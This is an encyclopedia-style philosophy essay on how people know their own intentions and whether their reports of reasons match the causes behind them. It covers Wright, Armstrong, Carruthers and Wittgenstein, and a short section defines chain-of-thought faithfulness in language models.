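# Knowledge of One's Own Intentions, and Whether Reports of Reasoning Match the Process Behind Them

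## What it means to know what you intended, and why you did it

Someone interrupted mid-sentence by a phone call can usually say afterwards what she was going to say, immediately and without looking for evidence. Philosophers treat this as a case of self-knowledge, which is knowledge of one's own feelings, thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) reports that most philosophers since Descartes have believed self-knowledge differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world, including other people's minds, but that they agree on little about what the difference is. Intentions are an awkward case because the intended action may never take place.

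The example of the interrupted speaker comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where it opens a long series of remarks on remembering one's earlier intentions, the subject of William Child's *Remembering intentions* (2010). Suppose Anna is discussing next week's meeting with colleagues. She says "I think we should ask", the telephone rings, and she stops. After the call, someone asks what she was going to say, and she answers that they should ask Maria to chair the meeting.

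That settles what she intended, at least for her colleagues. They might then ask for her reason, and she might reply that Maria knows the budget better than anyone. They might also wonder what process led her to say those words, and Anna may have no idea. Perhaps she thought of Maria because someone had mentioned her name ten minutes earlier, or because they had just passed each other in the corridor. Anna's other two answers could still be true. She was going to propose Maria, and Maria's grasp of the budget did make the proposal seem sensible to her. But if the budget occurred to Anna only when a colleague asked for her reason, she is right about what she intended and wrong about why.

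An intention is a state of being set on doing something. Anna may form one in advance, by resolving at breakfast to propose Maria, or it may be present only in the action itself, as when she starts a sentence she hadn't planned to say. A reason report states the consideration in light of which someone acted or answered. A process report states the causes or steps that produced the action or answer. The same sentence can be either kind of report. When Anna says "I proposed her because she knows the budget," she may be giving what she saw in Maria's favor, or she may be making a claim about what caused her to speak. Someone who sincerely explains her own conduct on poor grounds, without realizing they are poor, is confabulating.

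### Avowals

When Anna says what she was going to say, she makes an avowal, a sincere statement of her own state of mind that is not based on inference or evidence. Her colleagues take her word for it. First-person authority is the presumption that a person's avowal is correct unless there is good reason to override it.

People are also often good judges of their own honesty or patience, but the philosopher Crispin Wright (1998), in *Self-knowledge*, gives a more ordinary explanation for this. We are always present when evidence of our own character appears, so we have more of it than anyone else, though it is the same kind of evidence a friend would use. When people make an avowal, they seem to know in a different way, as well as knowing better. Wright, Smith and Macdonald (2000), in *Knowing Our Own Minds*, point out that this is unusual among facts about oneself. To learn your own height,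 for example, you need a tape measure, just as anyone else would.

Wright identifies the features that distinguish avowals, starting with reports of sensation such as "I have a headache" or "My feet are sore". They are groundless, meaning that it is out of place to ask "How can you tell?" They are also transparent: it would normally be odd for the speaker not to know whether what she says is true, though someone unsure whether he still has feet might not know whether they are sore. And they have strong authority. If the speaker is sincere and understands her words, what she says is true, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt her sincerity or her understanding.

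Avowals of attitudes, such as Wright's examples "I believe that term ends on the 27th" and "I am frightened of that dog", concern states of mind that have a content or an object. These too are groundless and transparent, but they have only weak authority. Others may accept them without first gathering evidence, but a sincere and competent speaker can be wrong through self-deception or wishful thinking. Her hearers may discount what she says if accepting it would stop them making the best sense of her behaviour.

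Intentions belong with attitudes such as hope, belief and fear. A person's authority about these attitudes is weak, but Wright thinks she cannot lose it entirely. If Anna turns out to have poor colour vision, her colleagues may stop trusting her about colours altogether. But they cannot decide that she is sincere and understands what she is saying, yet is chronically unreliable about what she hopes, believes, fears and intends, because that would be hard to reconcile with thinking of her as someone who has such attitudes at all.

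The philosopher Paul Snowdon objected that a road accident victim full of amphetamines might scream that he is in severe pain when a doctor can find no serious injury, and that we might discount what he says without calling him a liar or thinking he has misunderstood the word "pain". In a later reply, *Self-knowledge: the Reality of Privileged Access*, Wright accepts that the claims about authority and transparency must allow for panic, drugs, distraction and anything else that disables judgement. He also withdraws his earlier suggestion that it makes no sense to ask someone in pain "How do you know?" She can answer that she knows by having the pain, but she has no separate reason that another person could weigh. In that respect, a groundless statement is no stranger than "my screensaver just came on", said by someone looking at the screen.

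Snowdon also doubted that the division between sensations and attitudes covers everything, and Wright largely agrees. One of the exceptions, "I am heading home", matters for intention because it reports what the speaker is doing. It describes no particular feeling, and it is not obviously a report of an attitude like a belief about term dates, although people say such things of themselves as easily as they report sensations and attitudes.

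(Philosophers also use "transparency" for something else, a method of finding out what one believes by considering the world and not one's own mind. "The outward-looking method" is a less confusing name for that.)

### Emma works it out

People also reach sincere conclusions about their own minds in roughly the way an observer would. Wright takes his example from Jane Austen's *Emma*. Emma's young protégée, Harriet, confides that she loves Mr Knightley, an old friend of Emma's family, and has some hope that he loves her too. Emma is far more upset than she can explain, and asks herself why it is so much worse for Harriet to love Mr Knightley than to love Mr Churchill. After a few minutes' thought, she concludes that Mr Knightley must marry no one but herself.

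Emma interprets herself, beginning with a suspicion and accepting it because it explains her reaction. Her conclusion has none of the marks of an avowal. A friend could reasonably ask how she can tell, and it is not puzzling that she didn't know an hour earlier. She could also be sincere and still be wrong. Austen can stipulate, as Wright remarks, that Emma is right about her feelings, but a real person in her position might have mistaken wounded vanity for love.

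A statement's topic does not determine whether it is an avowal or a self-interpretation. A week later, Emma could say that she loves Mr Knightley with no more reflection than it takes to say that she is cold, and her statement would then be an avowal. Statements about intentions can also be of either kind. A man who notices that his errands keep taking him past his former wife's office may conclude that he means to run into her, interpreting himself as Emma did earlier. Anna does not appear to do this when the telephone call ends.

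Wright adds that Emma's self-interpretation had to start somewhere. Her evidence was that Harriet's news disconcerted her, and she did not infer this from anything else. He concludes that self-interpretation, though common, cannot be the basic case, because it usually relies on attitudes and reactions that the person can simply avow. Philosophers who think that we know our attitudes in general by interpreting ourselves would disagree.

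### Finding out or making it so

Wright observes in the later paper that the marks of avowals can be understood in two ways. They might describe a person's relation to her own mind, whose states she knows securely and without inference. Or they might describe how people talk, since it is out of place to ask her for grounds and proper to defer to her. If we start from the first description, it seems obvious that she must have some advantage over everyone else, and the task is to say what it is. Starting from the second leaves open whether she has any such advantage.

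On an investigative model, a person's intention exists independently of her opinion about it, and she finds out about it. On the inner-observation view, she detects it by something like perception, or by a monitoring mechanism that takes her mental states as input and produces beliefs about them. On the self-interpretation view, she infers it from her behaviour, circumstances, inner speech and feelings. An inner monitor would give her strong privileged access, meaning a way of knowing her own states that an observer with the same external evidence could not use. Self-interpretation gives her weaker access, because she has some extra evidence but reasons about herself much as she would about a friend.

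On a constitutive model, a person's own judgement, decision or avowal is part of what makes it true that she has the intention. Suppose one of Anna's colleagues says "All right, I'll take the minutes." It would be strange to say that he had inspected his mind and discovered an intention to take them. Constitutive models come in several forms, and they need not make anyone infallible. On the Default View, which Wright finds in Wittgenstein, a basic rule for ascribing states of mind is to accept a person's avowals unless overriding them makes better sense of the person.

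Special access and constitution may not be exclusive options. Elizabeth Fricker argues that the choice between them is a false one as it stands, according to the summary in Wright and colleagues' introduction to their collection. She thinks there is room for theories in which rules of language and empirical regularities together hold our concepts of mental states together, but she denies that any coherent account could make the authority of avowals wholly a matter of rules.

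### When the intention is over

Anna's statement is harder to explain than "I intend to leave early today". By the time she speaks, the intention has gone and she has not acted on it. She had stopped after five words that could have led to many endings, so even a colleague watching closely could only have guessed the rest. This is awkward for both sorts of investigative model, because there seems to be no intention left for her to observe, and very little evidence from which to infer one, unless her memory supplies it.

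It is at least as awkward for a constitutive model. The colleague's "I'll take the minutes" can help to bring an intention into being because the minutes are still to be taken, but nothing Anna decides after the call can make it true that, before the call, she was going to name Maria. *Memory, expression, and past-tense self-knowledge* (Child, 2006) defends realism about past attitudes, roughly the view that there was already a fact about what the person had in mind, whatever she now believes about it. Anyone who accepts that view needs to explain what her present judgement can still contribute.

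Asking someone what she intended may also lead her to form an answer instead of recalling one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry about belief, that a person who considers whether there will be a third world war, in order to say whether she believes it, may form a new belief instead of reporting the one she had. Likewise, Anna might think over who would make a good chair, settle on Maria on the spot, and mistake that decision for a memory.

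The marks of avowals only partly fit Anna's case. "How can you tell?" sounds out of place. But people often say that they have forgotten what they were going to say, and nobody finds it odd, so transparency is much looser here than for headaches. Her authority is also uncertain. Wright allows that someone with a bad enough memory can lose all credibility about what she recalls, but he holds that nobody can lose all credibility about what they hope and intend. Anna's statement concerns an intention and depends on recall, and it is unclear from Wright's contrast which rule should apply. In the later paper, he describes memory as mediating a person's awareness of her past, much as her senses mediate her awareness of the things around her. He finds it quite implausible that the near-guarantees he still defends for sensations have any counterpart for past states.

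### Text from a language model

Questions about reasons and processes also arise for language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model splits the text so far into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that recombine them according to settings fixed in training. The numbers inside the model while it processes a particular text are its activations. The model uses the final activations to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. It can affect the answer, because each new token depends on the text before it, but it is output, distinct from the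 activations that produced it. When a model explains an answer, the explanation may read like a reason report or a process report, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches the process that produced the answer. One can also stop a model in mid-sentence and ask how the sentence was going to end. One can then restore the text and let the model continue from the same point as often as one likes, whereas Anna cannot be returned to the moment before the telephone rang. The model's endings may differ if the software picks tokens at random.

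## Finding out one's intentions by inner observation or by interpreting oneself

Anna cannot go back to the moment before the telephone rang, so her colleagues have to trust whatever connects what she was about to say then with what she tells them now. On an investigative model, she finds out about her intention, and this connection is causal and could fail. Defenders of such models disagree about whether she detects the intention itself or has only signs of it.

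### A scanner in the brain

The philosopher David Armstrong held that mental states are states of the brain, and that in introspection one part of the brain registers what another part is doing. On this account, as Coliva (2004) describes it in *Self-knowledge*, when a person believes that there is a piece of paper in front of her, a physical mechanism responds to that brain state by producing another, her belief that she believes this. She has no sensation of the first belief and need not know that the mechanism exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Armstrong's description of the process as "a mere flow of information or beliefs". Armstrong counts the resulting belief as knowledge if the mechanism is reliable.

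This gives a simple explanation of the marks of avowals. Anna has no answer to "How can you tell?" because she is aware only of what the mechanism produces. She usually knows what she believes because the mechanism runs when she has the belief. Other people have good reason to take her word because the mechanism seldom goes wrong. When it does, she is sincere but mistaken.

In *Reading One's Own Mind*, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich give a more detailed design, in which the mind holds representations in a "Belief Box" and a "Desire Box". Each box stands for a group of states with similar causes and effects, not a place in the brain. Practical reasoning uses both boxes to decide what to do, then passes the decision to the systems that control action.

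Nichols and Stich add a Monitoring Mechanism. When activated, it copies a representation from the Belief Box, such as "the meeting is on Tuesday", puts the copy into the frame "I believe that ___", and puts the result back in the Belief Box. The person now believes that she believes the meeting is on Tuesday. Nichols and Stich say the mechanism would treat desires and intentions in much the same way. They do not give details for intentions, but presumably it would copy a decision on its way from practical reasoning to action. Copying requires no understanding of minds, so they think the mechanism could be innate and work in very young children.

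Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about it. If Anna says "I was going to propose Maria", she reports a state that a monitor could have copied. If she adds "because she knows the budget", and means this as a claim about what moved her, she needs more than the monitor provides. She also needs a theory of mind, the psychological knowledge that people use to explain one another. Nichols and Stich cite an experiment in which people took a dummy pill after hearing that it would cause palpitations. They then tolerated stronger electric shocks, but most denied that what they had heard about the pill made any difference. Nichols and Stich treat this as a mistake about causes, not an error in the monitor. On their model, Anna could be a very good judge of what she intended while often being wrong about why she intended it.

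Defenders of inner observation also point to people who report their thoughts accurately while showing almost no behaviour. Researchers have asked people to think aloud while multiplying 36 by 24, and compared what they said with the steps the sum requires. In another study, people saw two letters, such as R and P, and decided whether they were in alphabetical order. Afterwards they reported running through a stretch of the alphabet, and the number of letters they recalled matched the time they had taken. These results are strong evidence against the view that we know our minds only by watching what we do. They are weaker evidence against the view that we also listen to our inner speech, because silently reciting part of the alphabet is inner speech.

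### Keeping an intention for later

A monitor works on a person's current states. Philosophers generally use the word "introspection" for learning about current or very recent states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection. But Anna may be on the telephone for ten minutes, so memory has to cover that interval, which it could do in either of two ways.

The monitor may have run while Anna was speaking and given her the belief that she was about to suggest Maria, which she would then remember like any other belief. But she was thinking about the meeting and not about herself, so the monitor may not have run. In that case, some trace of the intention itself must have stayed in her memory, perhaps a partly used plan for a sentence, which she recovers when her colleague asks. This second possibility seems more likely for someone absorbed in a conversation.

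Macdonald's *In My 'Mind's Eye'* (2014) gives an example in which Sam asks Joe which opera he wants to see. Joe knows that there is one, but takes a moment to recall *Aida*. Macdonald distinguishes Joe's original desire from the recollection that now occupies his attention, and both from his judgement that he remembers wanting to see *Aida*. She thinks that people detect such states through a reliable causal connection, but one that doesn't require Armstrong's scanner. On her view, the recollection draws Joe's attention directly. Anna's case would have the same structure, and she could go wrong at either step. She might recollect an idea that she had only toyed with, or recollect the right thing and misjudge what it was.

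On this model, the intention is a real cause, however memory works. It would have made Anna say "Maria" if the telephone had not rung, and it left something behind that produces her answer now. Her answer is true if it matches the intention she had, whatever her present opinion. This fits well with Child's realism about past attitudes.

### Wright's kaleidoscope

Wright thinks the idea of inner observation is natural but hopeless. He imagines a man looking into a kaleidoscope that nobody else can look into. It would be pointless to ask the man for evidence about the patterns, since he can only say that this is how they look to him. If he has normal eyesight and is paying attention, his sincerity and understanding are enough to ensure that what he says is true, and he can hardly claim not to know what pattern is there. His reports have something like all the marks of avowals because he is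 the one at the eyepiece.

But the man's advantage depends on his circumstances, and if they changed, someone else could have it instead. Wright argues that no change of circumstances could put Anna's colleagues in a position to avow her intentions for her. Even a colleague with a knack for guessing what she is about to say would not share her view of it. So if Anna's avowals are observations, only she could ever make them. Everyone else's knowledge of her mind then looks second-rate, and it becomes hard to explain how they know that she has a mind at all.

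Armstrong would have rejected the premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed that one person's scanner could in principle be linked to another person's mental states, in a kind of telepathy. The monitoring mechanism makes this easier to imagine, because we could run a wire from Anna's intentions to a colleague's monitor and change the frame to "Anna intends to ___". If that is possible, Anna has her advantage only because of how people happen to be wired, and the worry about other minds loses its force.

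The wire does not settle whose word to take, however. Suppose the colleague reports that Anna was about to name Maria, and Anna sincerely says that she was about to name Tom. If her authority came only from a good connection, the others should ask which of the two has the better record and, if Anna failed often enough, stop consulting her about her own intentions. Wright denies that they could do this and still think of her as someone who has intentions. Coliva similarly objects that Armstrong makes it a matter of luck that people are generally right about their own minds, when it appears to be necessary. She imagines him answering that the appearance is an illusion. He could add that if the monitor almost never failed, people would accept one another's reports without checking, and might come to mistake this habit for a necessary truth.

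### What happens afterwards

Wright finds a further argument in Wittgenstein. We let people's later conduct count for or against the claim that they expected something, much as we do when we call someone patient. But if an expectation were an event before the mind's eye at a definite time, it would have taken place or not, whatever the person did afterward. The same goes for intentions. If the colleague who offered to take the minutes arrives without a pen, looks blank when someone hands him the pad, and mentions no change of mind, the others may well conclude that he never really meant to do it. Yet nothing he does at the meeting could undo an event that had already taken place in his mind.

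A defender of inner observation can drop the claim that an intention is an inner event and still hold that a monitor detects intentions. The monitor may copy a lasting state that normally leads to action, and later conduct may be evidence of whether the person was in that state. Similarly, a doctor who finds no antibodies in March may conclude that a vaccination in January did not work, without supposing that anything in March changed what happened in January.

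Philosophers also dispute whether anyone could recognize an intention by observing it, since part of what makes a state an intention is what it disposes the person to do. Paul Boghossian argued that inner observation could not reveal facts of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tyler Burge and John Heil replied that one can recognize a state without identifying the relations that make it what it is. Similarly, a shopkeeper can recognize a banknote without thinking about the central bank. These replies do not assume that people watch their mental states as if on a stage, and they are enough to answer the argument about dated events. They do not show that conduct is only ever evidence of an attitude, and Wright thinks the two are more closely connected. Little could be concluded from Anna's conduct either way, because if she says nothing about Maria after the call,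 she may have changed her mind or the conversation may have moved on.

Sydney Shoemaker objected to treating self-knowledge as a kind of sense. A rational person can be blind, so if introspection were a sense, a rational person who understood what beliefs and intentions are could still be "self-blind", unable to recognize her own. Shoemaker thought this impossible. Roughly, a rational person who understands belief can see that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it is." She would therefore say she believed it was raining whenever she was prepared to say it was raining, and nothing in her conduct would show that she lacked a sense other people had.

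The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies to Shoemaker. Amy Kind points out that even if every rational creature knows its own mind, it might do so by inner sense. Brie Gertler suggests that we could refuse to call a self-blind creature rational, which would make Shoemaker's claim true without showing that such a creature could not exist. People also forget every day what they were going to say and are no less rational for it, so even if rationality guarantees that Anna knows her present attitudes, it does not guarantee that she will remember a past one.

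### Overhearing oneself

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that people learn about themselves much as they learn about others, rather than through an inner scanner, but with the advantage of always being present. We "eavesdrop" on our own remarks and on our silent monologues. Nobody else can overhear Anna's silent monologue, but she interprets it as a colleague would interpret her spoken words. The process feels immediate, presumably because she seldom has to work at understanding a voice she has listened to all her life.

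In the 1960s the American psychologist Daryl Bem developed a similar idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs. Someone who finishes a second sandwich, for example, may decide that he must have been hungrier than he thought. Bem applied the theory especially to cases where inner cues are weak or ambiguous, so that a person is in much the same position as an onlooker. The theory therefore allows for strong cues that require no such inference, and people may have these cues when their self-knowledge feels immediate.

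The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik went further, arguing that children acquire a theory of mind at around three or four and apply it to themselves as well as to other people, and that practice makes the results feel immediate. As Coliva describes it, Gopnik compares this to an experienced physicist who seems simply to see an electron in a cloud chamber (a device in which particles leave visible trails) although she is applying a theory. Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff supported the view with evidence that children begin to answer questions about their own recent states at about the same age as questions about other people's. They can do so before three for perceptions, between three and four for desires, and at about four for false beliefs. Nichols and Stich reply that some of these parallels are real but their own account explains them just as easily, and that others don't hold up when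 examined more closely.

Nichols and Stich also question what evidence Gopnik thinks people apply the theory to when they work out their own mental states. If the evidence is only behaviour, people who sit still should have almost nothing to report. Gopnik suggests that we may also detect a vague "Cartesian buzz" of mental activity, but it is hard to see how anyone could infer from a buzz that she wants to spend Christmas in Paris. If the evidence includes the desire itself, she has already detected what the theory was supposed to help her discover.

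Krista Lawlor and Quassim Cassam are more specific about the evidence. In Lawlor's example, Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" go through her head. She might want another child, or she might be daydreaming. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she does want another child, because that best explains the thought. Cassam adds that even recognizing her feeling as a yearning for a child takes interpretation, which may draw on her recent envy of pregnant friends. As an inferentialist, he holds that knowledge of one's own attitudes rests on inference. The inference may be so quick that the conclusion seems simply to occur to her, but it still depends on the evidence. Katherine does have to think about it, though, which makes her more like Emma than Anna.

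### What reaches the interpreter

The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives a more exact account of the evidence in *Knowledge of our own thoughts* (2011), where he defends what he calls the interpretive sensory-access theory. On this theory, people use one "mindreading" faculty on both others and themselves. The faculty receives whatever the senses and the imagination make widely available in the mind, including inner speech, visual images, feelings and the sight of one's own actions, and interprets it in light of the situation. It does not receive judgements, decisions or intentions, so it has to infer them.

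Carruthers holds that when a man says silently, "I'll stop smoking," the sentence he hears is at best a sign of his decision, not the decision itself. Peters (2013) explains the argument in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*. A decision settles what to do, but the silent sentence settles nothing unless the man understands it, takes it to apply to himself, and has decided to act on it. The states that give the conscious sentence any effect are themselves unconscious.

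Carruthers attributes the feeling of immediacy to a shortcut. When another person says something ambiguous, or a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, we slow down and consider what she means. In our own case, he thinks, the mindreading faculty follows two simple rules: if you think you are in a certain mental state, you are, and if you think you are not, you are not. It accepts its first interpretation of our words, and we never notice that any interpretation took place. He also thinks these rules explain why philosophers in so many traditions have taken self-knowledge to be certain. Dominic Murphy, a philosopher who commented on the essay, doubts that ordinary people share this conviction, since they often ask one another "Is that what you really want?" Carruthers takes the question as a challenge to the sincerity of the person being asked.

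He also allows that people can say what they think before they know that they think it. Someone who is asked whether she believes there are clowns on Jupiter consults her memory about Jupiter, without first forming an opinion about her beliefs. The answer passes to the systems that produce speech, and she says that she believes there are none, learning that she believes this by hearing herself say it.

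Carruthers's main example is a kind of experiment in which students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Some students sign a statement that they are taking part freely, while others are left thinking they had little choice. Afterwards, only those who think they chose freely report less opposition to the fees, although their essays are typically no better than the others'. Bem would say that they infer their opinion from the essay. Carruthers thinks that the essay makes them feel bad, that they try out answers to the questionnaire and choose one that feels better, and that they then believe what they hear themselves say. If the first question is about how important the issue is, they play down its importance and then oppose the fees as strongly as before, which is hard to explain if they had already changed their minds.

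Murphy replies that the question may have changed the students' minds, for bad reasons, and that they then correctly reported their new opinion. Georges Rey, another commentator, suggests that the brain labels a representation according to the process that produced it, as a computer adds ".doc" to a file, and that the students failed to attend to the label. Carruthers answers that nobody has described the mechanism Murphy needs, and that one can blame inattention after any result. He predicts that people should go wrong about themselves when they have cues that would mislead them about someone else. This prediction is an advantage of his theory, although the students were reporting an opinion about fees rather than an intention.

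### Too little evidence, or the wrong kind

Wright objected that Emma's self-interpretation had to start from reactions she could simply avow. Coliva makes the same objection to Gopnik. A child who infers that she wants ice cream from her hunger, her walking towards the fridge and her belief that there is ice cream in it already knows that she has that belief. Cassam's response is that we interpret everything together, so there need not be a bottom layer of attitudes that we know without interpretation. Carruthers does have a bottom layer, but it contains no attitudes. In his earlier article *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) allowed that people can introspect perceptions and mental images. In *Metacognition without introspection*, Langland-Hassan (2009) replied that Carruthers did not need to allow even this, because the machinery for reading other people's minds could also deal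 with one's own sensations.

Jordi Fernández puts the objection differently. He argues that a person can treat an inner sentence as a sign of a belief only if she has some reason to think that such sentences and beliefs go together, and she could get that reason only by having checked her beliefs in some other way. Carruthers answers that we don't carry out such checks before understanding other people either. The interpreting system has to be reliable, but the person doesn't need to have shown that it is. Armstrong defends the scanner in a similar way, and anyone who accepts this defence from one of them should accept it from the other.

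Emma's case is still difficult for Carruthers because she was upset about Harriet's hopes in particular, and a bare unpleasant feeling would have given her little basis for interpreting herself. He has to say that she also interpreted what her feeling was about. He accepts this and supports it with choice-blindness studies, in which people defend a choice they did not make.

Rey's main complaint is that sensations and inner speech are too scanty for us to infer our attitudes from them. He imagines lying awake with an ache in his leg, an advertising jingle and images of Paris in his head, and a sudden memory of a trivial encounter with a neighbour. He could be confident that he was looking forward to Paris and resented the neighbour, but he doubts that he could have inferred this from what was in his head. Carruthers compares interpreting our inner speech to listening to a friend on the telephone,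 when we can hear doubt, hope or fear without seeing her face. He adds that the thought behind an inner sentence has already brought the relevant concepts to mind, so we seldom misunderstand ourselves, just as people who have been discussing money don't take "bank" to mean the side of a river. This is a good reply when there is inner speech to hear, but it doesn't help with someone who had not yet put the rest of her sentence into words.

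### Two hands and a magnet

Peters is sympathetic to Carruthers but thinks one patient's case is a serious problem for his view. The patient had anarchic hand syndrome, in which a hand makes complex, purposeful movements that the person cannot control. At dinner with her parents, she was dismayed when her left hand put leftover fish-bones into her mouth and, a little later, grabbed her brother's ice cream. People with utilization behaviour use whatever is in front of them, for instance by brushing their teeth in a doctor's office because someone has put down a toothbrush, but they see nothing odd in it. If people learn their intentions by interpreting what they do, it is puzzling that people with anarchic hand syndrome disown such actions and people with utilization behaviour do not.

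Carruthers could say that patients with utilization behaviour have a damaged mindreading faculty, and Peters cites some evidence that they do. Patients with an anarchic hand seem to have an intact one, since they can tell which of their movements they intended. But one man had an anarchic left hand, which troubled him, and utilization behaviour in his right hand, which did not. On this explanation, his mindreading faculty would seem to have to be both intact and damaged. Peters concludes that mindreading cannot be the only way people know their intentions.

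The argument works only if this man resembled other patients with utilization behaviour. His faculty might have been intact but received a warning signal about only one hand, in which case there would be no contradiction. Peters himself allows that some lower-level monitoring of movement might explain the case.

Peters's other criticism is more damaging, though narrower. Carruthers had relied on a 1992 experiment in which people heard a click and chose which index finger to lift, while a magnet stimulated one side of the motor cortex, making them more likely to lift the finger on the opposite side. Carruthers wrote that they claimed to have been aware of deciding to lift it. Peters found no such claim in the original paper, which reports only that 80 per cent of them were unaware of any effect on their responses. He also cites a study in which weak electrical stimulation of a nearby area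 gave patients an urge to move part of the body, and stronger stimulation made the same part move. If the magnet produced a similar urge, people who said they had wanted to lift the finger would have been right. But an urge is not yet an intention, so the criticism removes a piece of Carruthers's evidence without showing that people detect their intentions directly.

### What Anna might get wrong

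Both kinds of investigative model allow for Anna to be right most of the time, but they lead us to expect different mistakes. On the inner-observation view, she goes wrong when detection or memory fails. She may find no intention at all, or she may remember the idea of proposing Maria but forget that she had already rejected it. Such mistakes should be more common after a long or distracting call, and they should not be especially likely to match what her colleagues would have guessed.

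On the self-interpretation view, a person's report of her intention should often match what an observer with the same information would guess. Suppose that Anna was about to say "I think we should ask for more time", and that while she is on the telephone she overhears someone praising how Maria ran the last meeting. Afterwards she has the words "I think we should ask" and Maria fresh in her mind. A colleague with the same information would guess that she was going to propose Maria. Anna may sincerely say so too, without feeling that she is guessing. If she has no helpful cues and had not silently rehearsed the rest of the sentence, Ryle and Cassam should expect her to do little better than a colleague who knows her well.

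Carruthers could expect Anna to do better, because on his view she can answer first and interpret afterwards. If her plan for the sentence is still in memory, she may finish the sentence when her colleague asks, and learn what she meant to say by hearing herself say it. But her colleague's question differs somewhat from the one about Jupiter, because it is about what she meant to say a few minutes ago. If she asks herself whom they should invite to chair the meeting, she will learn only what she thinks now. She might repeat "I think we should ask" and say whatever comes next, but the ending could be different this time because the call has put other things in her mind.

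If overheard praise did mislead her, that would not refute Nichols and Stich's account, because they accept that people sometimes apply their theory of mind to themselves. They leave open which answer a person accepts when theory of mind and the monitor give different ones. Carruthers complains that theorists who accept two methods have not said when people use each one, which makes it hard to see what result would count against their view.

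An experiment on Anna's kind of mistake would also need an independent record of what she was going to say. Coliva raises this problem for Armstrong, pointing out that researchers can often recognize pain from injuries and screams, but have to ask people whether they hope for peace in the Middle East. If Anna had written her sentence down before the meeting, researchers could check her answer against it. But she would also remember writing it, and that memory is the sort of evidence she would use if she were interpreting herself.

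## Wittgenstein on remembering what one was going to say or do

Anna had not written her sentence down before the meeting, so on an investigative model she must rely on something else in place of the note, perhaps a stored copy of her intention or a set of clues from which she can work it out. Wittgenstein doubts that she relies on either. He discusses memories like hers in §§633–693 of *Philosophical Investigations* (2009, revised fourth edition). Child notes that the discussion also covers past wishes and emotions, and what someone meant by a word she used earlier. Many of the remarks are questions, or objections from an imagined opponent, which is partly why philosophers disagree about what he concluded.

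### What Anna has to go on

In §633 Wittgenstein asks whether someone who can finish an interrupted sentence must already have thought the rest of it. He answers no, unless we count the confidence with which she finishes it as our criterion for saying that the thought was already complete. We would then be adopting a rule for using the words "she had already thought it", not discovering a hidden sentence. But he adds that her situation, and the thoughts she had already had, contained plenty to help her finish the sentence.

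An earlier remark, §337, helps explain how a situation can do this. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (Hauptli, 2012) quotes the passage, in which an imagined opponent insists that a speaker must have the whole construction of a sentence in mind before she says it. Wittgenstein replies that intentions depend on their situation and on human customs. Nobody could intend to play chess if the game did not exist, and a speaker can intend a sentence in advance because she speaks the language. Similarly, Anna could be about to propose Maria without having the words ready, because her office holds meetings that need a chair and she knows how to make a proposal.

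In §634 Wittgenstein compares finishing an interrupted sentence to developing a train of thought from brief notes. His opponent says that he must be interpreting the notes, since they allow more than one continuation. Wittgenstein agrees that they allow more than one, but says that he remembered what he was going to say and did not choose between interpretations. Suppose a lecturer's card reads "budget, then Maria". A substitute would have to work out what the card meant, but the lecturer glances at it and carries on.

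The notes may contain very little. Anna may remember looking across at Maria, thinking about last year's overspending, and saying "I think we should ask". These memories fit equally well whether Anna was going to propose that Maria chair the meeting or that Maria explain the overspending. In §635 Wittgenstein compares such memories to a snapshot that is dark except for a hand, a hat or a bit of a face. The speaker is still as sure of the whole scene as if she could "read the darkness".

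He does not think these details are irrelevant in the way the colour of the carpet would be. But when Anna tells her colleagues what she was going to say, they do not learn that she had looked at Maria, and they do not need to guess it. According to §636, they only need to be able to fill in the picture with details of that kind, and this ability is part of understanding her.

Wittgenstein states his view of how a speaker remembers what she was going to say most directly in §637. A speaker who knows exactly what she was going to say does not read it off from some other process that she remembers from the time. Nor is she interpreting the earlier situation, because she neither considers it nor judges it. The inner-observation view seems to need something like reading off, and the self-interpretation view needs interpretation.

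### Why it looks like interpretation

Wittgenstein admits he is tempted to see an interpretation here, especially when someone says "For a moment I was going to deceive him." In §638 the opponent asks how anyone could be certain of that, when his actions and thoughts were so rudimentary. Wittgenstein replies that the evidence looks thin because we leave out its background. Someone who intends, for a moment, to pretend that he is ill needs a history that gives him a reason to pretend, such as a dinner he has been dreading. But Wittgenstein says that even this whole background was not the man's evidence for his statement.

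Wittgenstein doubts that a special experience of intending could supply the missing evidence. In §645 he tries to recall such an experience, but it vanishes when he attends to it closely. He instead finds thoughts, feelings, movements and connections with earlier situations, as if refocusing a microscope had brought a different layer into view. In §646 an opponent objects that he was looking at the wrong layer. Wittgenstein thinks there is something right about that, but replies that even if he did find a distinctive sensation there, such as a tickle that accompanied every one of his intentions, he would still need to say why he called it an intention.

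Wittgenstein also argues in §641 that inner speech would not have made the man's intention any more certain. Even if he had said to himself "Now I'm going to deceive him", he might not have meant the words seriously. Carruthers makes almost the same point about the man who silently says that he will stop smoking, and concludes that the man has to infer his decision from the sentence and other clues. Wittgenstein sees no need for an inference, and notes in §648 that people can forget the words they used and still remember precisely that they wanted to calm someone down.

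In §653 Wittgenstein imagines a walker who says she followed a map. The map is some lines on paper, and she cannot give any rule for reading them, although she followed them with every sign of reading a map. He then asks whether he could say that he reads off his past intention as if from a map, although there is no map. He could, but this would mean only that he is inclined to describe his memory in that way.

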